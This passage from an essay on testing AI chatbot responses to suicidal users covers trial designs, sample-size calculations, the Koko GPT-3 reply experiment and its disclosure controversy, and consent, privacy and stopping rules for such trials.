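The people who read the tailored message did say they were more likely to contact the helpline later, so a developer who measured only stated intentions would have counted the new text as a success. The Dutch result is a good reason to be less confident in the finding of Koko's trial, which also relied on what users said.

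About a third of the people in each group clicked a button that was right in front of them, whereas fewer than 10% of the site's usual self-test users go on to the contact page. Volunteers who finish a trial are probably more open to help, but the button's position may matter more than the text above it, and that would be easy to test.

In the largest trial of this kind, Reger, Legler and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 102,709 veterans who had contacted the US Veterans Crisis Line to receive nine friendly cards over a year, signed by either a clinician or a fellow veteran (*Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans*). According to health records, 7.6% of the clinician group and 7.4% of the peer group attempted suicide within a year. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.2 percentage points in favor of clinicians to 0.5 in favor of peers, so who signs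 the cards makes little difference.

Both groups got cards, so this comparison couldn't show whether the cards helped. Reger and colleagues therefore also compared veterans who were sent cards with callers who were not, most of whom had called before the program began. The two groups had almost the same rate of suicide attempts. A smaller share of the veterans with cards used outpatient mental health care (70.9% versus 75.1%), but after statistical adjustment they appeared more likely to use it (hazard ratio 1.19). The adjustment may well be right, since the pandemic began between the two periods, but a result that changes direction after adjustment is not very reliable.

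### Staggered rollouts and randomized offers

A staggered rollout in random order, as in the ASIST training trial, avoids much of this problem. A developer could introduce a new response region by region, which suits changes that affect a shared service. If a new message sends more people to a hotline, waiting times may grow for everyone in the country, including users who saw the old message. Randomizing whole regions could detect that harm, which randomizing individual users would miss.

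A trial that randomizes regions needs more people than one that randomizes individuals, because people in the same region resemble one another and each additional person adds less information. If each region had 1,000 users and just 1% of the variation in hotline use were between regions, the trial would need about 11 times as many people.

When users have to opt in to a feature, a developer can randomize who is offered it. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* describes a trial in US health systems in which researchers used health records to find outpatients at raised risk and randomly assigned them to usual care or to an offer of one of two programs. They followed everyone, including those who declined, through death records and insurance claims. OpenAI could similarly invite a random half of new users to set up a trusted contact, then compare how many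 in each group had one when a crisis came.

### How many people a trial needs

For two equal groups, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people in each group who have the outcome. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

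Suppose a developer hopes that new wording will raise hotline use from 20% to 23%. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.177) ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,900 people per group. If 41% of users answer the follow-up question, as on Koko, the developer would need to enroll about 14,000 people in total. A companion app with a million weekly users, 0.15% of them at risk, could enroll that many in about ten weeks. ChatGPT could do so in two hours, but a trial should run for at least several weeks because users may differ by time of day and day of the week.

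Van der Burgt and colleagues planned for only 775 people in total because they hoped for an increase from 39% to 49%. They expected 10% to drop out, but 36.8% did. A trial of that size can easily miss a gain of three percentage points.

Trials that measure suicide deaths need to be far larger. Detecting a fall in the yearly suicide rate from 0.5% to 0.4% takes about 70,000 people per group, and 0.5% is a very high rate even for people in crisis.

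Even that figure is too optimistic for a test of wording, because a new message that leads three more people in every 100 to use a hotline can't plausibly prevent a fifth of all the deaths. If those extra users were at average risk and the hotline saved all of them who would otherwise have died, the death rate would fall by 3%, from 0.5% to 0.485%. Detecting that would take about 3.4 million people per group.

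A developer also rarely has death records. The veterans' health system could follow its patients through its own files, but a chatbot company would need users' legal names and dates of birth to search a death register. Collecting these would be a serious intrusion, and the users who agreed to share them might differ from those who refused.

Most trials will therefore have to rely on more immediate outcomes, such as whether the person reached a counselor and how they felt the next day. A hotline could report how many contacts came through each version of a message, without naming anyone. Software can also estimate distress from the conversation. In *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia’s Online Chat Service*, Mazzer, Curll and colleagues (2025) counted words linked to distress and suicide in 6,618 crisis chats. Distress words fell by 0.79 standard deviations between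 the first and last thirds of the chats, and suicide-related words fell by 0.49. But words for positive emotions also became slightly less common, so part of the decline may reflect that people describe their problems at the start and say goodbye at the end. Such a measure is more useful for comparing two versions of a response than for showing that either one works.

### Koko's test of AI-assisted replies

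The best-known dispute over testing on distressed users began in January 2023, when Koko's co-founder Rob Morris described an experiment on Twitter. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that Koko had let its volunteers use GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to draft replies to about 4,000 people. The volunteers could edit, send or reject each draft. Recipients rated the 30,000 AI-assisted messages higher than messages people wrote alone, and response times halved. Koko ended the test after a few days because Morris found the replies "kind of sterile".

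Morris had tweeted that the approach stopped working once people learned a machine had helped, and many readers concluded that Koko had deceived its users. He later said that "people" meant his own team, and that each message carried a note saying it was written with Koko Bot. Critics also objected that no ethics board had reviewed the test. According to Gizmodo, Koko didn't legally need a review, because it was a private company working outside formal medical care. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, said people seeking mental health support are vulnerable and that anyone testing new technology on them should "overly disclose" what they are doing. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute made similar criticism, which the AI Incident Database reproduces.

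The criticism seems fair on disclosure and review. An outside reviewer would probably have asked what users would be told, and most of the trouble was over that question. But Koko wasn't necessarily wrong to run a test. If it had given the tool to everyone, it would have exposed more people to the same risk and learned less.

*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes the "A/B illusion", in which people object to an experiment comparing two policies even though they would accept either policy for everyone. A developer can expect this reaction to any trial involving suicide, even if the versions differ only slightly.

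### Is it safe to run these trials?

Past trials are fairly reassuring. *Ethical issues and practical barriers in internet-based suicide prevention research* surveyed 15 researchers who had tested online programs for people at risk of suicide. Half had struggled to get ethics approval, but none knew of any harm from their program. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* argues that such research is a moral duty, because so little is known about treating people during a suicidal crisis.

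However, a program that looks sensible can do harm. One of the two programs in the US outpatient trial was online training in coping skills, with messages from a coach. Over 18 months, 3.9% of patients offered it harmed themselves, compared with 3.1% of those in usual care, a statistically significant difference. Without a randomized comparison group, the health systems would probably never have noticed the difference. This is a strong reason to run trials and to be ready to stop them.

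### Consent and privacy

Asking for consent during a crisis is awkward because the person may be in no state to read a form. Morris has argued that such a request would drive many people away before they saw any help. But Van der Burgt and colleagues obtained consent from people with severe suicidal thoughts and enrolled enough of them within three months, without collecting names or IP addresses.

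How much consent a trial needs should depend on what it changes. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* suggests that comparing minor variations of usual care may count as quality improvement rather than research. The veterans' health system classed its trial of the cards as non-research and did not ask for consent, but recipients could opt out, and 70 did. A chatbot company could reasonably treat a comparison of two hotline messages the same way, provided it tells users in general terms that it runs such tests and lets them opt out.

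If a trial involves follow-up questions, links to health records or telling anyone else, the developer should ask for explicit consent, preferably before any crisis. In the *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, experts agreed unanimously that participants should know whether their answers could lead someone to intervene, who will see their data, and that they can't rely on the study to keep them safe. About 90% of the experts opposed excluding people because their risk was too high, though many crisis-line studies have done so.

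Privacy needs particular care because someone could lose a job or a relationship if a transcript about suicide leaked. Lifeline Australia removed identifying details from its chats before researchers saw them, and kept the data on a system it controlled. Many trials of wording need even less data, perhaps only the version shown, whether the person clicked, and a random code.

### Independent review and stopping rules

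The product team has an interest in keeping its own feature, so a developer should have people outside the company, including clinicians and people who have been suicidal, approve the trial even where the law doesn't require an ethics board. The same group, or a separate safety board, should see the results as they come in and have the power to end the trial.

The developer and the board should write the stopping rules before the first user enrolls. They might stop the trial if more users in one group report feeling worse, leave as soon as the message appears, or describe an attempt in later conversations. They should also watch hotline waiting times.

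Frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm, to about 14% if a board looks at the data five times and uses the usual 5% threshold each time. Trials normally deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at early checks. For a crisis response, it makes sense to apply that strict standard to early claims of benefit and a looser one to signs of harm, because stopping a harmless message by mistake does little damage.

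A small pilot can catch common problems but not rare ones. If none of 300 users comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean 12,000 people a week at the scale of ChatGPT in 2025. The developer should therefore expand in steps and keep a comparison group at each one.

Torous told Gizmodo that companies in digital mental health tend not to publish their failed experiments. A developer can guard against this by posting the plan, main outcome and stopping rules before the trial starts, and by committing to publish the result whatever it is. If a message failed to raise hotline use on one chatbot, that result would be useful to every other company about to adopt the message.
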